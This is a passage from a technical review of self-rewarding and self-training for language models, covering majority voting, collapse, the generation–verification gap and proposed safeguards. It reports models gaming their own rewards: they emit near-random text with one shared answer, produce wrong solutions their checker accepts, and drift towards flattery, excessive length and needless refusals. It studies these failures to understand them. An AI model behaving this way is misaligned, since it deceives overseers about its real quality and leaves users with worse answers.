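Of these methods, only self-rewarding has the policy grade its own answers. Yuan and colleagues chose this design because a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. Over three rounds with Llama 2 70B, the model got better at both following instructions and judging answers, so the loop can amplify good judgement as well as bad. The final version scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4.

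### How a mistake comes back as a label

The Louvre example shows where things can go wrong in one round of self-rewarding:

1. The policy writes several answers about visiting Paris on a Tuesday, and most of them send the tourist to the Louvre.
2. The same policy scores the answers. The parameters that produced the false claim now have to detect it, and if they fail, the false answers score well.
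3. A program takes the answers with the highest and lowest scores as a preference pair. The false answer now carries the label "chosen", and nothing in the pair shows that the label is wrong.
4. DPO reinforces the false answer, even if the rejected one had the right opening hours.
5. The updated policy becomes the writer and the judge for the next round. It makes the false claim more often, so fewer prompts produce a correct answer to compare it with. Its judgement may also have shifted, because the same parameters do both jobs.

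Random judging mistakes partly cancel out over many preference pairs. The damage comes from mistakes that the writer and the judge share, which are likely when one model does both jobs.

The judging instructions may not help the model catch its mistakes. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which asks the model to award up to five points. The first three points are for relevance, addressing a substantial part of the question, and answering its basic elements usefully. None of these explicitly requires the answer to be true, so a well-organised plan to visit the Louvre on a Tuesday, when it is closed, could earn all three.

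Some methods skip the judging prompt and reward the policy for being confident. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers convergence guarantees for self-rewarding, uses the log-probability of an answer under the current policy as the reward. With $\beta=1$ and the current policy as the reference, the formula given earlier for the best policy squares every probability and rescales the results. If there are two possible answers and one starts at 60%, its probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three updates, whether or not it is correct.

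### A case that can be calculated

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding with a judging prompt has worked mainly for general instructions and does poorly in mathematics. For questions with a short final answer, a majority vote can replace the judging prompt. The policy samples several solutions, the most common final answer is treated as correct, and the policy is rewarded for each solution that reaches it. The policy can learn from this vote because it is often more accurate than a single solution.

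Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why the resulting label may be wrong. One is bad luck: with few samples, the vote may miss the answer that the policy gives most often. The other is that the policy's most common answer is itself wrong. With two possible answers and an odd number of samples, the probability of a wrong label is

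$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the policy's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $V$ is the probability that the vote does not select the most common answer. If the policy is right with probability $\rho$ and the vote uses $m$ samples, $V$ is at most $e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$. More samples therefore shrink $V$ towards zero but do not change $B$.

Suppose the policy answers some prompts correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. The table shows how often the vote gives a correct label for each kind of prompt and for two mixtures of them.

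| Samples per vote | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time | 70% of the first kind, 30% of the second | 30% of the first kind, 70% of the second |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% | 46% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 61% | 39% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 69% | 31% |

When the wrong answer leads, $B=1$ and the formula becomes $U=1-V$, so more samples make the label worse. Agreement among the samples doesn't show whether the leading answer is right, because the answers split about 60 to 40 either way. Wang and colleagues point out that one generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information.

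Training then makes the majority answer more common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect when solutions that match the vote get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If each round trained the policy to its optimum, the odds of the majority answer would rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a correct answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, while one that starts at 40% would fall to 20%, 8% and 3%.

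The labels change even faster. After one such round, a vote of 15 gives the correct label more than 99% of the time for the first kind of prompt, up from 79%. For the second kind, it gives the correct label less than 1% of the time, down from 21%. Almost none of the disagreement that might have pulled the policy back towards the correct answer remains.

If the policy converges fully to the initial majority answer on every prompt, its final accuracy equals the share of prompts where the correct answer led at the start. Accuracy rises from 54% to 70% if the correct answer led on 70% of prompts, and falls from 46% to 30% if it led on 30%. The same training rule therefore turns an eight-point difference in starting accuracy into a 40-point difference.

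This idealisation assumes two possible answers, no lucky early votes that put the other answer ahead, and no influence of one prompt on another. Real training breaks all three assumptions to some extent. Wang and colleagues found that trained models failed some problems that the initial vote had got right and solved some that it had got wrong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still solved about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had got right.

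### Why the early leader wins

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse the same process with any number of answers. In the simplest version of their model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is just the answer's own probability $p_i$. An answer gains when $p_i$ is above the average reward, $\sum_j p_j^2$. The log-ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

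$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i-p_j$$

The more common answer always pulls further ahead, so the order of the answers never changes. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the correct one 35% and another wrong one 25%. Each answer's reward is its probability, so the average reward is 34.5% and the correct answer gains slightly at first. But the leading answer grows faster and raises the average reward. The correct answer soon falls below that average, and its probability then shrinks until it eventually vanishes.

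Developers try to prevent this with exploration, meaning any term that rewards the policy for keeping several answers available. Hwang and Hwang show that the outcome depends heavily on the term's coefficient. Suppose the term pulls the policy towards giving all $n$ answers equally often. If the coefficient is below $1/n$, only policies committed to a single leading answer are stable. If it is above $n/(4(n-1))$, every policy becomes uniform and therefore useless for answering questions. With ten answers these limits are 0.10 and 0.28, and between them the outcome depends on the starting policy.

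A bonus for rare answers is more practical. If $N$ of $G$ samples give the same answer, each of them gets an extra reward of $-c\log(N/G)$. Consider a nearly collapsed policy, where $G-1$ samples agree and one differs. Each majority sample gets 1 point for agreeing and almost no bonus, while the differing sample gets $c\log G$. The differing sample has the higher total reward when $c\log(G-1)>1$. For groups of eight, $c$ must be above 0.51.

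The threshold also depends on where the bonus enters the algorithm. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When seven of eight samples agree, this roughly triples the reward for agreeing. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up, so it has to be two to three times larger.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, using 128 MATH-500 problems chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for between 66% and 79% of the tracked problems after 200 steps. With a bonus added before the division at a coefficient of 0.6, it had done so for at most 2%. Adding the bonus after the division, at the same coefficient, did not prevent collapse in any of the five runs.

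The table shows how this affected accuracy. Pass@1 is the share of single answers that are correct, and pass@32 is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers is correct. In the last column, a separate reward model picks the best of 32.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Voting, no bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Voting with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

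The 48.1% is close to the 50% that the idealised calculation predicts when half the majorities are right. On these problems, voting mostly made the policy give the majority answer more consistently, without making that answer more accurate. This improves single answers but removes correct alternatives. The bonus preserved the alternatives but lost almost all the gain in pass@1. For someone with a good external judge to pick from 32 answers, the untrained model was better than either trained one.

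Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. It can only keep the correct answer available until some other signal, such as a verifier, favours it. The proof covers one question at a time, and the experiment used one model family and problems chosen to be difficult. Neither shows that voting is generally worse than no training.

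### Gains followed by collapse

On larger datasets, self-training can appear to work for hundreds of steps. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes over 32 solutions to each problem, and trained the same model on correct answers for comparison. On held-out competition problems, majority voting roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched the best results from training on correct answers.

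On the third set, DAPO, which contains about 17,400 problems, mostly from competitions, the model trained by voting improved for 400 to 600 steps. Then its accuracy collapsed, and its self-assigned reward jumped at the same moment. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Such a policy gets a perfect score from voting because all its samples agree.

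The calculation above can't explain this. If each prompt converged to its own leading answer, the policy would still get the prompts with a correct majority right. But the prompts share parameters, so the policy can learn a single rule that makes its answers agree on every prompt. Hwang and Hwang saw something similar when they trained a model on 64 multiple-choice questions and it ended up giving the same letter as the answer to most of them.

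Another experiment by Shafayat and colleagues helps identify the cause of the collapse. They had the untrained model vote on every problem, stored the majority answers as fixed labels, and trained the policy against them. The policy still wrote new solutions throughout training. It did about as well as the policy with constantly updated labels, and training stayed stable. The stored labels included all the initial wrong majorities, so wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse. For the collapse to happen, the policy also has to be able to change the labels by changing its answers.

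Here, unusually, old supervision is safer than new. In the comparisons by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, fresh answers helped, but the judge stayed the same while the policy changed. Fixed votes also keep the standard constant, whereas updated votes let the policy change the standard used to judge it.

He et al. found the same rise and fall in performance with five different rewards that a model can compute from its own output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. These choices mostly affected how soon performance declined. Even with the most stable combination, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

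How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or a related measure of confidence declined more gradually.

To see how training affects answers to individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time. For 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's top answer was not.

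Training on mistakes doesn't always hurt performance elsewhere. When He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems whose initial majority answer was almost always wrong, its accuracy on other competition problems still improved. Training on 32 or 128 ordinary problems also remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. Small sets may also be stable because the training signal runs out. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they get the same reward and there is nothing left to reinforce, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree.

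### Weak starting models

Wang and colleagues applied majority voting to five models and reported accuracy after a fixed amount of training, rather than at the best stopping point. The results below, sorted by each model's starting accuracy, are for 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Before training | After training on its own votes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
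| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The three weakest models got worse and the two strongest improved. Five models are too few to show exactly where the effect changes from harm to improvement, but one would expect this pattern if weaker models start with wrong majority answers on more questions.

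Average accuracy is only part of the explanation. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems with free-form answers, the same Llama model started at only 18.5% but improved to 29.9%. The correct answer can get the most votes with far less than half of the total if the mistakes are spread across many wrong answers. A multiple-choice question has fewer wrong answers, so it may be easier for one of them to get the most votes.

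The clearest failure was on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8% accuracy. Almost all of its majority labels were wrong, but its samples agreed more and more until they were nearly unanimous, while its accuracy fell to zero. The method proposed by Wang and colleagues also collapsed there. It addresses sampling error by making training more cautious when votes are split, but here the votes were becoming unanimous.

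He and colleagues also trained seven models this way and recorded each model's collapse step, the point at which fewer than 1% of its self-assigned rewards were accurate. Three models collapsed within 22 steps, and the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. The researchers therefore recommend the collapse step as a test of a starting model that takes little compute, and state that it needs no correct answers. But by their own definition, measuring the accuracy of the rewards requires comparing them with the correct answers.

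### Honesty, harmlessness and other open-ended preferences

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with one correct answer. He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods from their study and note that many tasks have no suitable way to count votes. Votes are hard to count on a medical question, for example, because two honest answers may share hardly any sentences and two dishonest ones may differ by only a word.

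The distinction between random and systematic error should still apply when the answer isn't a number, because it follows from how averaging works. Averaging several of a policy's verdicts on honesty will help if they vary at random. But if the policy consistently mistakes confidence for knowledge, asking it again will only make the wrong verdict more certain.

Judges of open-ended answers make systematic mistakes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found continuing biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of its evaluations. The comparisons isolated features such as flattery that were likely to mislead the models, so this figure isn't their general error rate. *Meta-Judging with Large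 Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models acting as judges can favour models similar to themselves. A policy judging its own answers is the extreme case of this similarity. These studies measure judges at one point in time, so they show that judges have biases that self-grading could amplify, but not that it does amplify them.

Agreement among a model's answers is also a weaker guide to good behaviour than to correct arithmetic. Different valid methods of solving an equation lead to the same number, so a common answer is more likely to be right. There is no similar reason for honesty to be the most common behaviour. If a policy flatters the user in 60% of its answers, a reward for consistency will make it flatter more often. If it refuses 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same reward will make it refuse more of them.

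The most extreme failure, in which the model gives the same answer to everything, is probably less likely with a judge that reads the question. He and colleagues found some support for this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Instead of rewarding confidence, they had the model check each of its own solutions. The accuracy of its verdicts fell around step 200, apparently because the policy had learned to produce wrong solutions that the checker accepted, but then recovered while the solutions continued to improve. But checking a sum is much easier than checking whether an answer is honest, so a judge of open-ended answers may not recover in the same way.

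A failure would also be harder to notice. Shafayat and colleagues could see the collapse, even though the model's own reward was still rising, because they had correct answers for their test problems. Yuan and colleagues measured much of their progress with AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers. If that judge also scores long, confident or flattering answers higher, a policy drifting towards them will appear to improve.

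## What makes self-grading informative, and which safeguards help

A model's verdicts on its own answers can be mostly right without helping it improve. If a policy answers 90% of questions correctly and approves everything it writes, 90% of its verdicts are right, but the approved answers are no better than before. A policy that answers only 10% correctly has more to gain if it recognises 70% of its correct answers and 70% of its mistakes, because about 21% of the answers it approves are then correct, about twice its original accuracy.

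For a single question, let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $a$ the share of correct answers that it approves, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. Keeping only the approved answers changes accuracy by

$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

This is the generation–verification gap defined earlier, written for a judge that approves or rejects each answer. It is positive only if $a$ is larger than $b$. With $p=40\%$, $a=80\%$ and $b=40\%$, accuracy among the approved answers rises to 57%. Mistakes that the writer and the judge share, such as the claim that the Louvre opens on Tuesdays, push $b$ towards $a$ and the gap towards zero. If the mistakes sound more convincing than the correct answers, $b$ can exceed $a$, and training on the verdicts makes the policy worse. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, since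 selecting among them can't then change the accuracy.

### Measuring the gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been instruction-tuned. Each model wrote 128 answers to every test question in GSM8K and MATH and graded each answer once. The researchers compared the accuracy of the answers whose grades passed a threshold with the accuracy of all the answers.

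The smallest models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had a zero or negative gap with nearly every judging method, although they solved some of the problems. The gap also depended on how the models were asked to judge. Some medium-sized models, such as Llama-3 8B, had no gap when the score was just the probability they gave to the word "Correct", but the medium and large models always had one when they wrote out their reasons before giving a score.

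A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so the team also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. When the model graded by writing out its reasons and giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute, but the ordinary gap showed no such trend. When one model graded another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the writer's. A larger model is better at both judging and writing, so when it grades itself, the gap grows only if its judging improves faster than its writing.

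Most models couldn't improve themselves on information retrieval, or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. Self-grading therefore probably wouldn't help in the Louvre example, because checking a museum's opening hours takes the same knowledge as stating them. Checking a sum can be easier than solving the problem it came from. LLaVA could catch some of the objects it had invented, as described earlier, because it could check them against the image.

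The gap also fell to about zero within a handful of rounds of self-training, at a rate that didn't depend on model size, and the answers became less varied. This loss of variety may be one reason the gap closed, because $p(1-p)$ in the formula falls to zero as the answers to a question converge.

Song and colleagues recommend measuring the gap directly because accuracy after training can be misleading. Some of their fine-tuned models scored higher than the filtered answers they were trained on, but only because they had learned the benchmark's answer format.

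### Sharpening what the model already knows

A model that learns from grading its own answers receives no new facts about the world, so any improvement has to come from information it already has. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training makes this information easier to use by shifting probability towards the answers the model itself rates most highly, a process they call *sharpening*.

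Because a model writes one token at a time, it can hold information that it doesn't normally use. Suppose it starts an algebra problem by substitution 60% of the time and by factoring 40% of the time. Its most likely continuation has a probability of 30% after substitution and 90% after factoring. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, chooses substitution and produces a solution with a probability of 18%. The most likely solution uses factoring and has a probability of 36%. Finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore sample many answers, compare their probabilities and train on the most likely one.

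If the reward is the log-probability of an answer under the starting policy, the best solution to the usual KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 11, so a solution twice as likely as another becomes 2,048 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that filtering answers by self-reward and fine-tuning on those that remain is the best possible approach in the worst case, provided the starting model gives good answers often enough to sample them. In theory, methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can avoid this requirement.

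None of this guarantees that the most likely answer is correct. Huang and colleagues assume it is and test that assumption with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples often gave better results than greedy decoding, and fine-tuning on answers chosen this way preserved some of the benefit. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, also tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct solutions to MATH problems than to its wrong ones. This result is weaker evidence because it pools different problems, and solutions to easy problems may be both more probable and more often correct.

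### Three rounds with Llama 2 70B

In the experiment that gave self-rewarding its name, Yuan and colleagues relied partly on human data to teach the model to judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They then had this model write evaluations of other Open Assistant answers and kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings, which left 1,630 examples of good judging.

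The first iteration was supervised fine-tuning on both sets of examples, and only the next two used self-rewarding. In each of those two, the current model chose its preference pairs from four answers to every prompt, using the average of three scores for each answer. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts.

| Model | Added training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
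|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | – | 65.1% |
| Iteration 1 | Judging examples checked against human rankings | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2 | Pairs judged by iteration 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Iteration 3 | Pairs judged by iteration 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The human-checked examples raised the judge's accuracy by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds together added three more. Among answers the model gave full marks, the share that people had ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in the last round. Starting with a good judge seems to have mattered more than continuing to improve it.

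The win rates come from GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, and the model's answers more than doubled in average length between iterations 1 and 3. Blind comparisons of answers to 50 prompts also favoured the later models, although the researchers did the judging. Mathematics and logical reasoning showed little or no improvement. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-rewarding rounds, and accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Claude 2 also provided outside supervision by comparing successive checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

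Later experiments with a smaller model were less encouraging. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* repeated the procedure with Mistral-7B, including 2,000 judging examples at the start. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.7% to 12.6% after the first round of self-rewarding, but was back to 10.7% after the third. Its judging accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers, was about 50%, the same as guessing.

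The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B was a somewhat better judge, with an accuracy of about 60%. Its ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, similar to the result with Llama 2 70B. But its answers nearly doubled in length, and its length-corrected win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. Yuan and colleagues didn't report length-corrected win rates, so some of the improvement in their table may also come from longer answers.

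### A theorem about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic account, in which repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. The reward is the same as in sharpening, except that it changes with the policy in every round. The central quantity is the *policy condition number*,

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*$ is the starting policy's most likely answer to prompt $x$. If the policy always gives the same answer to each prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 1. For a language model it can be enormous even when every token looks fairly certain. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000.

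A round of training fails on a prompt, by the paper's definition, if the new policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half. For any method that trains once on $n$ pairs, there is a difficult case in which the share of failures is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. With about 38,000 pairs and a starting policy like the one above, the trained policy can fail on a substantial share of prompts, whatever algorithm is used.

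After $T$ rounds with $n$ new pairs each, the share of prompts on which the policy gives its favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is, leaving out constants and logarithms, no more than

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{\,T-1}}}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the sequence assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a most likely answer and the second most likely. The second term in the bracket, which contains the condition number of the starting policy, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Each round makes the policy more concentrated, which makes the next round's signal easier to learn. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that the influence of a bad starting policy disappears, and that this protects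 against a flawed model amplifying its biases.

The bound still depends on the starting policy, though, because the definition of $c$ includes round zero. This means $c$ is at most the lowest probability that the starting policy gives to a favourite answer, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and going from one round to infinitely many lowers the bound by at most a factor of two.

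In the 100-token example, $1/\sqrt c$ is at least 194. With 10,000 pairs per round, and with $\gamma\delta=1$ for simplicity, the bound stays above 1.9 after any number of rounds, so it is uninformative, because the share it bounds can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take nearly four million pairs per round. The real process may do far better than the bound.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't refer to the correct answer. Its reward is the model's own log-probability, so success means assigning high probability to whatever answer the model already rates most probable. A policy that replies "0" to every question has a condition number of 1, the best possible value. If a policy's most probable answer is wrong, such as that the Louvre is open on Tuesdays, convergence raises the probability of that wrong answer to near 1.

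The theorem also can't explain the Llama 2 results, although the paper cites them in support. Yuan and colleagues used a judging prompt and human-checked examples, so their reward could score an unlikely answer above a likely one. Their win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first self-rewarding round and 5.1 in the second, rather than leveling off as the theory would suggest.

### Labels that the policy cannot change so quickly

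Convergence alone offers no protection, so researchers have tried to weaken particular links between a policy's mistakes and its rewards. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to make majority voting more stable. In their example, a model trained with majority voting correctly computes $109+33=142$ but then gives 0 as its final answer.

In one version of the method, an outside model, Qwen3-32B, paraphrases every question. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other, so an answer that depends on the wording receives less reward. In another version, the labels are the majority answers of a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each step, the copy moves about 1% of the way towards the current policy at the start of training, and far less by the end. At the initial rate, it would take about 70 steps to close half the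 distance to a fixed policy. A sudden change in the policy's answers therefore hardly affects the labels.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests (MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024) after training on about 14,100 problems from DAPO, the dataset on which self-voting collapsed in earlier experiments.

| Starting model | Own votes | Votes on the other wording | Votes by the slow copy | Correct answers |
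|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9% | 57.4% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 40.7% |

The slow copy improved on ordinary voting by three to eleven points and closed much of the gap with training on correct answers. Adding paraphrases to it made almost no further difference. Paraphrases alone added about two points for each model on the smaller MATH training set, where training stayed stable, but the method still collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DAPO's questions are harder to paraphrase in varied ways. Comparing answers to two wordings of a question also can't expose a policy that answers 0 to every question, because its answers always match.

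The copy needs to change, but slowly. Freezing it lowered the average for Qwen3-8B-Base from 61.3% to 58.5%, because its labels never improved. With slow updates, the labels became steadily more accurate, while those from ordinary voting improved briefly and then became almost entirely wrong. This refines an earlier finding by Shafayat and colleagues that labels fixed at the start kept training stable.

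Some of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier. It could probably solve many of the GSM8K problems but failed to present its answers in the expected form. Comparisons between training methods mostly avoid this problem.

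The slow copy adds no outside information. The paraphrases rely on an outside model, but that model only rewrites the questions and provides no information about which answer is right.

### Two policies instead of one

Even a slowly updated copy of the policy eventually picks up the policy's mistakes. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use several policies to set the reward, and define three measures of what goes wrong when only one policy sets it. Let $r_i$ be the reward that answer $i$ receives in training, $r_i^*$ the reward it should receive (1 if correct, 0 if not), and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy would assign using only its own samples.

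- *Reward noise* is the average of $|r_i-r_i^*|$, the size of the errors.
- *Self-feedback bias* is 1 minus the average of $|r_i-\tilde r_i|$. It equals 1 when the policy completely determines its own rewards.
- *Symmetry bias* compares the amount of reward that correct answers miss with the amount that wrong answers wrongly receive. It is the ratio of the two, minus the ratio one would expect if errors struck right and wrong answers equally often. A negative value means that too much reward goes to wrong answers.

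If six of ten solutions share a wrong answer, three are correct, and one has a different wrong answer, majority voting gets nine of the ten rewards wrong, so the noise is 0.9. Rewarding each solution by how common its answer is lowers the noise to 0.58, because the correct solutions receive some credit.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the rewards in controlled ways to separate the effects. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Stronger self-feedback helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

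Their remedy trains two policies on different questions, so that they stay somewhat different, and pools their answers to set the rewards. The reward follows the majority more strictly when confidence in the pooled answers is high, and gives more credit to less common answers when it isn't. Finally, the remedy merges the two policies by combining their parameters, so the result takes no more compute to run than a single model. The next table compares average results on six mathematics benchmarks for methods that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO.

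| Training signal | Single answers correct | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The policy's verdicts from a judging prompt | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Credit for common answers | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Tan and colleagues report a relative gain of 6.2% over the best earlier method, or 2.2 percentage points. The two policies together wrote as many training solutions as the single policy did in the other methods, so extra samples don't explain the gain. The judging prompt left the model at about half its original accuracy. Giving credit to common answers limits the damage from a wrong majority but still did worse than majority voting, so lower noise on the hard questions isn't enough.

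Disagreement between the policies only weakly indicated that the majority answer was wrong. The method keeps fewer solutions for training when confidence in the pooled answer is lower, but on average it kept 12.0 of 16 when the majority was right and 11.3 when the majority was wrong. It still reduced the noise in the wrong cases from 65.5% to 50.5% by changing which solutions it kept.

Pooling adds no outside information when both policies come from the same base model. It can correct a mistake that one of them picked up in training, but not one they both started with, because that mistake still gets the most votes. After training, the model also solved slightly fewer problems in eight attempts than before, so it had become less likely to produce some correct solutions.

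### Checking one verdict against another

A single model can also supply two judges, the judging prompt and the reward implied by DPO, described earlier. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* found that in Mistral-7B the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as if both had chosen at random. Disagreement on new pairs grew slightly over three rounds, from 49.5% to 52.5%.

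Keeping only the pairs on which two judges agree helps if their mistakes are independent. If one judge is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, they are right on 78% of the pairs where they agree. If the weaker judge is only guessing, the figure is 70%, so its agreement adds nothing. Agreement also doesn't help if both judges make the same mistakes.

The proposed method trains on pairs where the judges agree and adds a loss that pushes each judge towards the other's confident verdicts. It also collects verdicts with two prompts and with the answers in both orders, and it penalises long answers later in training. The length-corrected win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0.

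| Judge for Mistral-7B | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judging prompt | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Reward implied by DPO | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Both internal judges, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

This is a large gain, and the method raised the instruction-tuned version's win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%. No single component accounts for the gain, since the final score stayed between 22.4% and 23.8% when the researchers repeated the last round for Mistral-7B with one component removed at a time. The two judges were more accurate on RewardBench when they agreed than either was alone. In the instruction-tuned model, that advantage gradually shrank with plain self-rewarding but grew with consistency training.

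Training judges to agree is riskier than selecting cases where they already do. It can remove the independence that made their agreement informative, and two judges that both score flattery highly would pass every consistency check. The method needs no outside judge during training, but the starting model had learned from supplied judging examples, and the researchers added the length penalty because they knew of a common bias.

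CREAM, an earlier method by Zhaoyang Wang and co-workers, applies the same idea over time by using regularisation to keep the rewards implied by DPO consistent from one round to the next. This can reduce the influence of verdicts that change erratically, but not of mistakes the model makes in every round. CREAM adds no outside information, since both sets of rewards come from versions of the same model.

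### Declining to choose

Sometimes neither answer deserves to win. *S-SPPO* deals with this in SPPO, the self-play method that uses PairRM as its judge. PairRM often gives one answer a high chance of winning even when the two mean practically the same thing, and training then teaches the policy to exaggerate a trivial difference. The remedy moves the judge's estimate $P$ towards 50% as the answers become more similar:

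$$P_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12+(1-S)\big(P-\tfrac12\big)$$

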